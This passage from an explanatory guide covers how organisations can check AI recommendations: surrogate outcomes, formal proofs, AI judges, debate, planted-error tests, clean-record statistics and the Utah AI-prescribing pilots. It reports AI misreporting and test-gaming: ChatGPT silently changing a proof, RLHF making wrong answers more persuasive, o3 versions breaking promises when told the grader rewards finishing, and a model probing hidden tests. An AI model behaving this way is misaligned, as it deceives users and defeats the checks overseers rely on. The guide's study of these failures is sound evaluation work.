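Suppose past customers who were still active after a month brought in £200 on average, and the others brought in £50. In the trial, the advice raises the share of active customers from 60% to 70%. Predicted revenue rises from £140 to £155 per customer, so the advice appears to be worth £15.

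*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three conditions for this to be right. The trial must assign the advice at random, or at least in a way that customers' recorded backgrounds fully explain. The link between early behaviour and later revenue must be the same in the trial as it was in the past. And the early measurements must capture the advice's whole effect on revenue, so once the company knows a customer's early behaviour and background, learning whether the customer received the advice wouldn't change the revenue prediction.

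The last condition, called *surrogacy*, fails if the advice keeps customers active by giving large discounts. If each active customer then brings in only £170, the true average with the advice is 0.7 × £170 + 0.3 × £50 = £134. The advice loses £6 per customer while the index shows a gain of £15.

The index can mislead even when the early measurements carry the whole effect, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains. For example, enthusiastic customers use a service more and stay longer. If the company didn't record enthusiasm, the past data will exaggerate how much extra use makes people stay. Sending reminders to everyone else may increase their use without making them stay as long as expected. In the worst case, known as the *surrogate paradox*, the early measurements improve while the real outcome gets worse.

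A famous medical example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s. Heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. Two of the drugs did suppress them, but patients who took these drugs died more than twice as often as patients who took a placebo. A system that recommended these drugs would have scored very well if it had been judged only on whether the irregular beats were suppressed.

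A well-built index can still work. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index with actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the treatment's effect. But choosing whom to target using revenue from the first one to six months was not detectably better than the company's existing practice. So even a stand-in as obvious as early revenue is worth testing against some real long-run results.

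*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) tested the method on 200 experiments at Netflix, where short- and long-run effects often differ because novelty wears off, people tire of a feature, or clickbait attracts them only briefly. The study concluded that running more and shorter experiments is probably worth the loss of reliability. That makes sense for a company that makes many decisions and can reverse a bad one next month, but a town that builds one sea wall can't average out its mistakes.

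The town also has no suitable past data. To learn which early signs predict floods 35 years later, it would need records that began at least 35 years ago, and the relationship between those signs and floods may have changed since then as the climate warmed. The relationship may also not hold for advice that nobody has followed before, because it may produce the familiar early signs in an unfamiliar way.

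The town can still ask for forecasts that can be checked sooner. Suppose the system gives a 40% chance that the local sea level will pass a certain mark by 2031. It puts the chance of the flood by 2060 at 45% if that happens and 20% if it doesn't. These figures match its original forecast, since 0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 20% = 30%. In 2031 the town can score the sea-level forecast and replace the 30% with either 45% or 20%, depending on the result. It still won't know whether the 45% and the 20% were right.

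## Checking the work behind a recommendation

The coastal town can't wait for the flood, but it can examine how the system arrived at its 30%. This helps most when checking the work takes less skill than doing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

Some claims are easier to check than others. Suppose an AI recommends a delivery route of 200 miles. A dispatcher can quickly confirm that the route visits every customry and measure its length, but confirming that no shorter route exists could mean ruling out an astronomical number of alternatives. The dispatcher usually doesn't need to do that, because if the current route is 230 miles, the new one is an improvement even if a shorter one exists. Similarly, it is much easier to confirm that an encryption scheme has a particular flaw than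 to confirm that it has none.

| Check | Example | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A computer verifies every step of a mathematical argument | Whether the formal statement means what its author intended |
| Running it | Code recovers a secret key | Whether the test resembles real use |
| Decisive experiment | Engineers chill two kinds of valve seal to see which leaks | Whether another explanation predicts the same result |
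| Reasoned argument | A report makes the case for a higher sea wall | Every premise and step, and whether anything is missing |

Checks range from formal proof, which relies least on human judgement, to reasoned argument, which relies on it most. A buyer should ask for the strongest check the problem allows.

### What a formal proof settles

Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it, which is slow, and they can miss mistakes. A formal proof breaks the argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains. Writing formal proofs used to be very tedious, but AI systems became good at it in the summer of 2026. When the startup Axiom Math formalised a theorem whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

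In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, it holds that a wave may focus very sharply for a moment but focuses much less at a typical moment. IT之家's news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026) dates the written proof to 18 October. The models translated the proof into Lean, a language for formal proofs, the next day.

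Lean verified that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. People can rely on that without trusting OpenAI or following the argument. But they still had to judge whether the formal statement correctly expresses Sogge's conjecture and whether the written proof is sound.

A formal statement can differ from what its author meant in ways that are easy to miss, even when the proof of it is correct. Suppose a company wants a proof that its ordering software never lets stock fall below zero, and the programmer represents stock with Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Subtraction on these numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean will then confirm that stock never falls below zero, even if the software accepts an order for five valves when only three are left.

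To catch such mistakes, someone who knows the subject has to read the formal statement and every definition it uses. They can also check whether the statement has the consequences it should. Local smoothing implies the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, so a formal version of local smoothing that didn't imply it would be suspect. These checks are far less work than reading the proof, but they still take an expert. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 other mathematical results. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% had complete Lean proofs, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14.

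A correct formal statement can also answer a different question from the one people care about. Another OpenAI model proved that Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics, exists in a strict mathematical sense. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five physicists checked that the Lean version matched the problem but didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the official description of the Millennium Prize problem excludes this weaker kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties. Lean can't settle this objection because it concerns what the theorem is worth.

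A Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof published beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is −1 at $x = 0$, where the expression is 1. When they asked for a Lean version, ChatGPT used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have believed the written proof was correct.

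Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. To bound one quantity, the paper needs four extra derivatives (rates of change) of a function, while the Lean version needs five and so proves a weaker result. For another bound, the Lean version uses a different argument and gets a different formula. They don't say that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The differences don't matter to someone who needs only the final theorem, but a researcher who borrows one of these intermediate results from the paper is relying on a result that Lean hasn't checked.

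### Running the attack on HAWK

HAWK is a method for signing digital messages, designed to resist quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard, and experts had reviewed it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly \$100,000. The model discovered a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK that nobody had exploited. The expected number of steps needed to recover the key to a small version, HAWK-256, fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a 67-million-fold reduction.

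Confirming the attack takes much less expertise than finding it. Its code takes a few hours to break a weakened version of HAWK that the designers had published as a challenge. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, notes that anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys and signs messages. They can do this without understanding the symmetry that the reviewers had missed.

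The run doesn't prove Anthropic's conclusion that the attack halves the effective strength of full-size HAWK keys. Those keys are still far too strong to break this way, so the conclusion rests on an analysis of how the computation required grows with key size. People also had to judge what the weakness meant for HAWK. Its designers could restore the lost security by doubling the key size, but small, efficient keys were the main reason to choose HAWK.

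Anthropic's second result had no such test. The same model found a way to make the best attack on a shortened version of AES, the standard cipher for most encrypted data, 200 to 800 times faster. The faster attack still needs the encryptions of $2^{105}$ messages chosen by the attacker. A billion computers, each encrypting a billion messages a second, would take over a million years to produce them. Since nobody can run the attack, two researchers had to check the reasoning. They took nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct, though the model had found it in a week. The blog's author still thinks it's unclear how much of the speed-up is real.

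A buyer can often test an AI's claim directly. If an AI claims that new software will process invoices faster, the company can time the software on last month's invoices before reading the AI's argument.

### A decisive experiment

Some advice depends on an explanation that nobody can prove or run but an experiment can test. Suppose an AI advises the valve company to change its rubber seals because the old ones stiffen in the cold and leak. The company's engineers blame the leaks on rough machining. They could take valves from the same machine, fit half with old seals and half with new ones, and leave them in a freezer. The valves with old seals should leak much more if the AI is right, while both kinds should leak about equally if the engineers are right.

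Both sides should write down what they expect before the experiment. If a clear difference between the seals has a 90% chance under the AI's explanation and a 5% chance under the engineers', seeing that difference favours the AI's explanation by 18 to 1. An experiment is decisive only if the rival explanations predict different results. Testing only valves with old seals would settle little, because both sides expect those to leak. People still have to judge whether a night in a freezer is similar enough to several winters outdoors, and whether a third explanation fits the result equally well.

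### AI models as judges

The sea-wall report contains only an argument, which people can check by reading it carefully if enough of them are qualified. When an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture about distances between points, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it, according to OpenAI's *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*. Few organisations can have experts check every recommendation this way, so many have an AI judge grade them instead.

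Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that strong AI judges agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But people can prefer a wrong answer, and the study also measured three biases:

| Bias | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Show the same two answers in both orders | GPT-4 kept its verdict 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24% |
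| Length | Pad an answer with reworded repeats of its own points | GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, GPT-4 9% |
| Own output | Compare the judge's verdicts on its own answers with people's | GPT-4's answers won about 10% more often with itself as judge, Claude-v1's about 25% |

The length test used only 23 answers, and Zheng and colleagues thought their data too limited to show that judges favour their own output. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work found judges do recognise and favour their own writing, and linked this partly to how familiar the text is to them. The judges tested are old, and newer ones may be better or worse, so an evaluator should repeat the tests on the judge they plan to use.

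These tests don't require a reference standard. To deal with position bias, the evaluator can ask for each verdict with the options in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdicts differ. To measure length bias, they can add text that contains no new information and see whether the score rises. Both tests check only consistency, so a judge can pass them and still be wrong.

Checking whether a judge favours its own family of models requires a second, unrelated judge. For example, a judge might give a system from its own family 8.1 and a rival 7.1, while an unrelated judge gives them 7.7 and 7.3. The first judge's gap is 0.6 points larger. That may be favouritism, or the first judge may have noticed a real strength, so the difference justifies investigating but not simply deducting 0.6 points.

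DeShong and colleagues combined checks like these to choose a judge for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Five judges scored two candidate models on seven measures, using 200 practice scenarios. The researchers first looked for missing, repeated or constant scores, then compared small judges that ran on the researchers' own computers with two commercial ones. Next they tested for favouritism, then checked whether the choice of coach depended on the judge.

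The screening revealed problems that the averages hid. One candidate's answers sometimes broke off early, which partly explained why the other led in 29 of the 35 combinations of judge and measure. One commercial judge also reported invented facts that no other judge found. The researchers detected no favouritism and couldn't reliably tell which candidate was better.

No dental hygienist had graded any of the answers, so the study doesn't show whether the chosen judge is accurate. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that judges can agree because they share a bias. They treat the screening as a way to save experts' time and propose that experts then grade a sample without seeing the judges' scores.

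### Critique and debate

A judge who can't find a flaw may still recognise one when someone points it out. In *critique*, one model looks for flaws in another's answer and the judge decides whether they are real. In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and reply to each other before the judge chooses. Researchers hope that debate favours the honest side, because an argument for a false answer must contain a false step, which the opponent can show to the judge.

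In the town's case, one model might defend the 30% while the other argues that the calculation counts the land's sinking twice. The councillors can't model the climate, and nobody present could answer the original question. The debate has reduced it to a narrower one, which an engineer can answer by checking whether the same four millimetres a year appear in two columns.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested debate with two-choice questions about stories. Only the debaters could read the story. After a debate, human judges were right 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% for judges who had only the question. A program checked the debaters' quotations against the story, so judges had some facts they could trust. Judges may find it harder to overcome a gap in expertise than a gap in access to a text.

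Two later experiments also found gains. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change 4 to 10 percentage points more accurately with two opposed AI advisers than with one. In the DeepFact experiment, specialists became far more accurate once they ruled on an AI checker's objections.

The results were less encouraging when the judges knew which answer the AI favoured, as real users usually do. For *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people to answer two-choice questions outside their expertise. Participants had help from a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of the questions, and were told that it was right most of the time but not always. Half read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it, while the others went straight to the conversation.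 Reading both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

There is a simple reason why such help often fails to raise overall accuracy. Someone who always accepts the answer of a model that is right a share $m$ of the time is also right a share $m$ of the time. Suppose a method raises the judge's accuracy by $g$ on questions the model gets wrong and lowers it by $l$ on questions the model gets right. Compared with always accepting the answer, the judge gains only if

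$$(1-m)g > ml, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{g}{l} > \frac{m}{1-m}.$$

If the model is right 75% of the time, critique or debate improves on accepting every answer only when the accuracy gained on the model's wrong answers is more than three times the accuracy lost on its right ones. At 95%, the gain has to be more than 19 times the loss. The better the system, the more harm a judge can do by overruling it, so a test of critique or debate should always include accepting every answer as a baseline.

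In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people researched the model's long answers online, and some also received guidance from the model on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic study and found that, on factual questions, participants who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were less likely to be right. Much of the success in that study may have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy helps less as models become able to answer every question their users can.

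These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models probably write better critiques, but they may also write better defences of wrong answers.

### When persuasion and correctness come apart

A judge can tell only whether an argument is convincing, and false arguments can be convincing. Recchia and colleagues note that Khan's team also tested single advisers who argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, and so became less accurate. Qiu and colleagues' experiments with deceptive models showed that AI judges have the same weakness.

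Training can widen the gap. Developers often train models on people's approval, and a model can win more approval either by being right more often or by making its wrong answers harder to detect. With invented figures, the second route looks like this:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 50% | 50% |
| Correct answers that people approve | 80% | 85% |
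| Wrong answers that people approve | 40% | 65% |
| Overall approval | 60% | 75% |
| Approved answers that are correct | 67% | 57% |

The model is no more accurate, and its users' approval is now less reliable, but a developer who watched only the approval rate would report a 15-point improvement. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, though some models do learn to seek high grades for their own sake.

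Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on human approval and then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models' answers more convincing but no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a text and by 18 points on programming tasks. People with more time might do better, but a busy manager may well have less than ten minutes.

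One reply is that these models had no opponent. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that training models to win debates made AI judges more accurate, while training a lone adviser to persuade did not. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters helped judges find the truth. An opponent can therefore make persuasive skill useful, at least for questions about a text. Debate works less well if both debaters share a misconception, or if the dispute never narrows to a step the judge can check.

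Another reply is to reward something other than approval wherever possible. A developer can train a model on whether its program passes hidden tests, or whether the proof checker Lean accepts its proof. This is a good idea, but a model trained that way may still learn to exploit gaps in the tests. There is also no such test for advice like the sea-wall report.

### Planting errors to test the checker

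An evaluator who doesn't know which arguments are sound can still test a checker by planting errors in some of them. The evaluator might swap two figures in a cost table or delete an assumption that a conclusion needs. Because the evaluator knows where the planted errors are, they can grade the checker on whether it finds them. The checker can be a person, an AI judge or a whole procedure such as debate. Most of DeepFact's hidden claims were planted errors of this kind.

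The test must also include unaltered arguments, because a checker that rejects everything catches every planted error. A false alarm can mean losing a good idea. During the HAWK work, one of Anthropic's AI agents rejected the key idea as infeasible before another developed it into the attack.

Suppose a checker catches 30 of 40 planted errors and wrongly rejects 10% of sound arguments. Its catch rate is 75%, though with only 40 errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 86%. If 20 of the next 100 recommendations contain a serious flaw, its value depends heavily on whether the real flaws are as easy to catch as the planted ones:

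| Catch rate on real flaws | Flawed advice it stops | Flawed advice it passes | Sound advice it stops | Share of passed advice that is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, as in the test | 15 | 5 | 8 | 6% |
| 30%, because real flaws are subtler | 6 | 14 | 8 | 16% |

In the second case, the checker hardly helps, since 20% of the advice was flawed before checking. Real errors are often subtler than planted ones, because the system that made them usually failed to catch them. The evaluator should therefore base the planted errors on mistakes the system has made, and also test the checker on some real errors.

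In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to critique AI-written code, using subtle bugs that people had inserted. On naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, with fewer false reports.

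An evaluator can also use planted errors to test whether a second checker is worth adding. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 of the 40 errors. If their mistakes are independent, they should miss only two or three of the same errors. If they miss eight of the same errors, the second checker adds little, and the evaluator should replace it with one that works differently, such as an engineer who recalculates the figures instead of another AI model that reads the same report.

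Checkers may try harder if they know they are being tested, so the evaluator should mix the planted errors into ordinary work and remove them before anyone acts on the advice.

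## Deciding how far to rely on the system

Suppose a hospital has checked 100 of an AI system's recommendations and found nothing seriously wrong with any of them. The system may be safe, but even a system that fails once in 50 cases on average has a 13% chance of getting through 100 without a failure.

The limit on rare harms in the Nairobi trial applies to any clean record. After $n$ independent cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. (The exact limit is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$.)

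| Cases without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as | Failures that would mean per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

With one failure, the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7, so after one failure in 500 cases the failure rate could be as high as 0.9%. The rule covers only failures that someone would have noticed, and only future cases that resemble the past ones.

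### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne treatments to adults. The AI uses photos of the patient's face and a questionnaire, and can prescribe only creams, gels and other treatments applied to the skin. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, in the first stage two physicians must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second stage, physicians review prescriptions weekly, after the AI has issued them. In the third, they check at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

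The first stage covers 100 patients and the second up to 500, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). To move on, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. By the 3/n rule, if there is no serious harm among 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and with 500 patients it could be as high as 0.6%.

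The true rate is probably far lower, because acne creams rarely do serious harm. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) lists redness, dryness and peeling as the most likely side effects. But this also makes a clean record weak evidence about the AI, because a system that picked one of the eight permitted drugs at random would probably have one too.

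The agreement target has a different weakness. A physician may approve a prescription that doesn't improve the patient's skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports Nolla's claim that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases. Approving a reasonable prescription is also easier than independently choosing the same one. If physicians chose first and were right 90% of the time, even a flawless system would usually miss the 95% target.

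The Utah office's *Regulatory Relief Process* offers a better way to interpret agreement. It tells companies to compare how often physicians disagree with the AI with how often they disagree with each other. In an earlier pilot, the company Doctronic used AI to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, though the sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic. A presentation by the State of Utah adds that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, which suggests that 91% is a reasonably good rate.

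None of these figures show whether patients benefited. About three months into that pilot, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no robust evidence of benefits, because most outcome measures would come in later phases. Checking safety first is reasonable, but a company could then earn lighter supervision before anyone knows whether its advice helps.

Nolla could measure outcomes fairly easily. It already checks on patients weekly and must send the state monthly reports that include any outcomes it has observed, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Dermatologists could compare photos from before treatment and 12 weeks later without knowing whether the AI or a physician chose the drug. Randomly assigning patients to the AI or a physician would make the comparison fair.

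The pilot also requires the AI to stop and refer certain patients, such as those who are pregnant or have severe acne. For this requirement, $n$ should be the number of patients the AI should have referred. If there were eight among the first 100 and the AI caught them all, it could still be missing up to 31% of such patients. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because the $3/n$ shortcut is too high for such small numbers.) Testers can get a more useful answer by running hundreds of invented patients through the system.

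Checking 10% of prescriptions each month is a weak safeguard while the AI writes few of them. If it writes 100 a month and 5% contain an error, there is about a 60% chance that a sample of ten will include no errors. Physicians also review every reported side effect, so the errors most likely to be missed are ones that patients don't notice, such as mistaking another rash for acne.

### When a person should overrule the system

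Assuming there are two options and all mistakes are equally bad, a person who overrules a system improves accuracy only if they are right in more than half of those cases. As with critique and debate, this gets harder as the system improves. If the system makes only 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, a doctor who overrules it 100 times has to catch all 50 to break even.

People often fail to tell right advice from wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right and their first answer was wrong, and 20% of the time when the reverse was true.

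The study compared giving people the AI's advice with a procedure that keeps the two judgements separate. A person and the AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's advice breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. Explaining the AI's answers usually didn't close the gap.

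The study's averages imply that the person and the AI disagree on about 340 of every 1,000 cases, and that the AI is right on 210 of those.

| How to settle disagreements | Settled correctly, out of 340 |
|---|---|
| Always keep the person's answer | 130 |
| Show the person the AI's advice and let them decide | 175 |
| Let an independent second person break the tie | 210 |
| Always follow the AI | 210 |

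On average, then, always following the AI would have been as accurate as consulting a second person to break ties, and cheaper. The second person is needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. But Berger and colleagues point out that a human expert can be held responsible for a decision, and that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-stakes uses.

A short calculation shows when the second person is worth having. Suppose that each person is right with probability $h$, the AI is right with probability $a$, and their errors are independent. The tie-break procedure overturns the AI only when both people disagree with it. This improves accuracy only if

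$$\frac{a}{1-a} < \left(\frac{h}{1-h}\right)^2.$$

Two people who are each right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) together outweigh an AI only if its accuracy is below 94% (odds of 16 to 1). If the AI is better than that, overruling it does harm on average, even when both people think it is wrong. The threshold is lower if the two people tend to make the same mistakes. In one of the datasets, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy and the AI with 87%, so using a person as a tie-breaker would make the decisions less accurate.

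These are averages, and a person sometimes knows a fact that the system was never given. A buyer who hears that supplier B's factory flooded this morning should tell the system and ask again, or overrule it if there is no time. People should also be able to stop an action that could do serious and irreversible harm, since a needless delay usually does much less harm.

For other cases, the organisation can require people to give a written reason for overruling the system, then compare the results by type of reason. It might find that people are right 70% of the time when they cite a new fact and 35% of the time when they cite a general feeling. It should then stop accepting a general feeling as a reason. To make this comparison, it has to follow the system's advice in a random share of the cases where people want to overrule it.

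People also need practice to be able to take over when a system fails. In an experiment with about 300 chess players, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had an AI reveal the best move at some critical moments. The players did better on those moves but worse on the following ones, which they had to find alone. When the AI only warned them that a moment was critical, they improved less on those moves, but their later moves improved too. Both kinds of help were better than none. For experts, the warnings alone gave more than 70% of the benefit of being told the move.

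### Testing whether experts add information

An expert can be less accurate than an algorithm and still know something useful that it doesn't. To detect this, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, proposed a test that uses past cases:

1. Pair up patients whose data look the same, or nearly the same, to the algorithm.
2. Within each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' decisions, then count how many decisions match the outcomes.
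3. Repeat this many times and see how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

If the doctors used only the data that the algorithm has, swapping their decisions between patients should make no difference on average. If the real decisions beat nearly all the swapped sets, the doctors must have used other information, such as how ill the patient looked.

Only pairs in which both the decisions and the outcomes differ provide evidence. Suppose there are ten such pairs, and in nine the doctor admitted the patient who got worse and sent the other home. If the decisions were interchangeable, a result at least this good would happen about 1% of the time.

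Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score based on nine facts was arguably more accurate than the physicians at predicting who needed hospital care. Yet the test gave strong evidence that the physicians' decisions contained information that the score lacked, which comparing their accuracy alone would not have shown.

The test can also help a hospital decide which patients need a physician's opinion. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) grouped patients with the same risk score. Within most groups, the physicians' decisions still predicted who would do badly, including among patients just above and just below the cutoff for admission. If the decisions predicted nothing in some group, the hospital could rely on the score there. Finer groups are less useful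 because they are so small. Grouping the 2,893 patients by identical data produced 669 groups, most with only a handful of people.

These results concern a simple score. A newer AI that reads the physicians' notes may already have the missing information, so the hospital should repeat the test by pairing patients for whom the AI gave the same advice. The test also works best when the decision doesn't affect the outcome it is scored on. If admission prevents a patient from getting worse, a good decision to admit looks like a mistake. Even if the physicians do add information, it may be better to give their opinion to the system as one more input than to have them make the final decision.

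### Why a good record may not carry over

A system's track record applies only to the version that produced it. When the model, its instructions or the documents it can search change, the organisation can run the old and new versions on a saved set of past cases. Suppose the old version failed on 1% of them and the new one gives different answers on 4%. Even if every changed answer is wrong, the new version fails on at most 5% of these cases. Reviewers can therefore concentrate on the answers that changed.

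A record can also mislead when the cases change. Suppose a system fails on 1% of simple cases and 10% of complex ones. If 90% of its cases are simple, it fails 1.9% of the time. Encouraged by this, a manager starts sending it a larger share of complex cases. Once half the cases are complex, it fails 5.5% of the time, although the system has not changed.

Utah's tighter rules for the Doctronic pilot deal with this problem. The AI could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of drugs needs its own 250. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over ten groups, each would have had only 25, and a clean record would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to 11% in each group. With 250 in each group, a clean record is consistent with a rate of up to 1.2%.

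Nolla will face the same question if it expands. Its chief medical adviser told KSL that he hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and the company is exploring birth control. A good record with adult acne would be some evidence that the system can treat teenagers' acne well, but almost none that it can prescribe contraceptives.

The remaining danger is that the system behaves differently when someone is grading it. Developers often train models by scoring their output with an automated grader and reinforcing the behavior that scores well. A model trained this way may learn to do what its users want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what users want.

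To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in one training run and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other's claimed the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

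| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended much more on what the documents said about the grader. An evaluator who saw only the 9% figure would have thought that version trustworthy.

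The run included no safety training, so these figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The experiments also cover only coding tasks, and the invented documents may have influenced the models in unintended ways. But released models exploit tests too. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which GPT-5.6 Sol submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

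An organisation can reduce this risk by waiting until the system has answered, then choosing at random which cases to grade. If nothing in the question shows whether anyone will grade the answer, the graded answers should be representative of the rest. This doesn't help with questions that nobody can grade.

### From checkable to uncheckable questions

The coastal town has to decide whether a system's good record on floods in the next year justifies trusting its forecast for 2060. The case for trusting it is that both answers draw on much the same knowledge and reasoning, and models that are good at one task tend to be good at others. A question about 2060 also looks much like a question about 2028, so a system that behaves well only when it expects to be graded may treat them the same way. People often reason this way, as when they trust an experienced surgeon with an unusual operation.

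The system's record on checkable questions may not carry over to other questions, because checkable questions are not a random sample. They tend to have clear answers and quick feedback, which also makes them the easiest to train on. On questions without checkable answers, developers may have rewarded the model for sounding convincing. Højmark and colleagues also argue that if a model has learned to follow its grader, nothing ties its behaviour to its developers' wishes when no grader is present. Their experiments changed what the model learned about the grader but didn't test what happens without one.

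The town can partly test how far the system's record carries over. It can compare the system's accuracy one month, six months and two years ahead, and see how fast it falls. It can also test the system on a kind of question that nobody used to train or select it. If accuracy holds up across several such gaps, it is more likely to hold up across another, though a gap of 34 years is much larger than any the town can test.

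The town can also ask how wrong the forecast would have to be to change the decision. Suppose raising the wall costs £10 million and would prevent £100 million of damage in a flood. Leaving aside interest, the wall is worth raising if the chance of a flood is above 10%. The system's estimate is 30%, so the advice is right unless the estimate is at least three times too high. If the threshold were 28%, the town would need far more confidence in the system.

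### A hospital whose AI disagrees with its doctors

Suppose a hospital treats 5,000 patients a year for skin infections with one of two standard antibiotics. About 1,000 of the patients have diabetes. An AI system recommends one of the drugs for each patient and disagrees with the doctors in 15% of cases, or 750 a year. The hospital decides in advance to count a treatment as successful if the infection has cleared up after 14 days. A nurse judges this without knowing whether the doctor or the AI chose the drug.

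For the first month, the system runs in the background and the doctors' choices stand. The hospital logs every patient, including those on whom the doctor and the system agree. Each entry contains:

- the doctor's choice and reason, recorded before anyone sees the system's advice
- the system's choice, its probability of a cure with each drug, its version and the information it received
- the drug the patient took, the result after 14 days and any serious reaction

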